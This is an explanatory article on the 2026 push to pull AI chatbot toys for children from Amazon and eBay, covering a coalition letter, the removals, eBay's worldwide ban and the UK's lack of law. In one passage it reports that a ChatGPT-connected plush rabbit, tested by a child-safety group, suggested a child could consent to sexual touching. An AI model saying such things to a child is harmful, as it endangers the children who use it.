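On 23 November 2026, before either ban began, more than 155 organisations and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling AI toys immediately. The signatories included Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's Anxious Generation Movement. They asked the companies to keep the toys off sale until independent testing shows that they are safe, including for children's psychological development, to correct contradictory age labels, and to offer refunds to families who have already bought one (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*).

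A requirement to prove psychological safety is very hard to meet. A laboratory can count how often a toy gives dangerous advice, but showing that a toy does not harm a child's development would take years of research. A maker that needed such proof before selling anything might never get it.

The labeling demand is much easier to meet, since a seller only has to make a "3+" title agree with an age setting of 16 to 18. Sellers may have picked the older range to avoid the safety paperwork Amazon asks for with children's products. A seller could also point to that range under California's age limit of 16, but the advertised age would count against the seller there, and federal regulators would be unlikely to consider a label reasonable when the title contradicts it.

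Most of the toys came from little-known third-party sellers, which makes them slow to remove. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) summarises a Guardian report about a plush rabbit that connected to ChatGPT. When the British group Alliance 4 Children tested it, the toy suggested that a child could consent to sexual touching. Amazon removed the listing, but the group said the rabbit was back 48 hours later under another seller's name, and Amazon had to remove it again.

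By 2 December Amazon had removed most AI toys for children from its US site, though Fairplay told Giella that a few had "slipped through the cracks". AI companions for adults stayed on sale. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once the ban begins. Miko, which has more to lose from the bans than most companies, told Giella that it supports clear standards and is working to comply with state laws.

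eBay, which had not joined Amazon at first, went further on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*, quotes its new policy, which covers toys "designed or advertised for children" that connect to a companion AI chatbot. The wording resembles California's, but it applies in every country where eBay operates. Amazon's removals cover only the United States and Canada, as Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, points out.

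Britain has no law banning chatbot toys, and campaigners counted nearly 30 of them on Amazon's site in late October. J. Paul Wright, co-chief executive of Alliance 4 Children, told Giella that the British government has the power to act but has not used it. A member of the House of Lords raised the issue in October, and ministers have consulted on toy safety and the duties of online marketplaces.

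A marketplace can stop selling a product within days and across borders without having to prove its case in court, but it can reverse that decision just as quickly. Amazon requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, which implies that it expects to stock some of them again where the law allows. It has told PIRG that approved brands must meet extra safety and privacy requirements, but campaigners are still asking it to explain how the approval works and to let child development experts help write the criteria.
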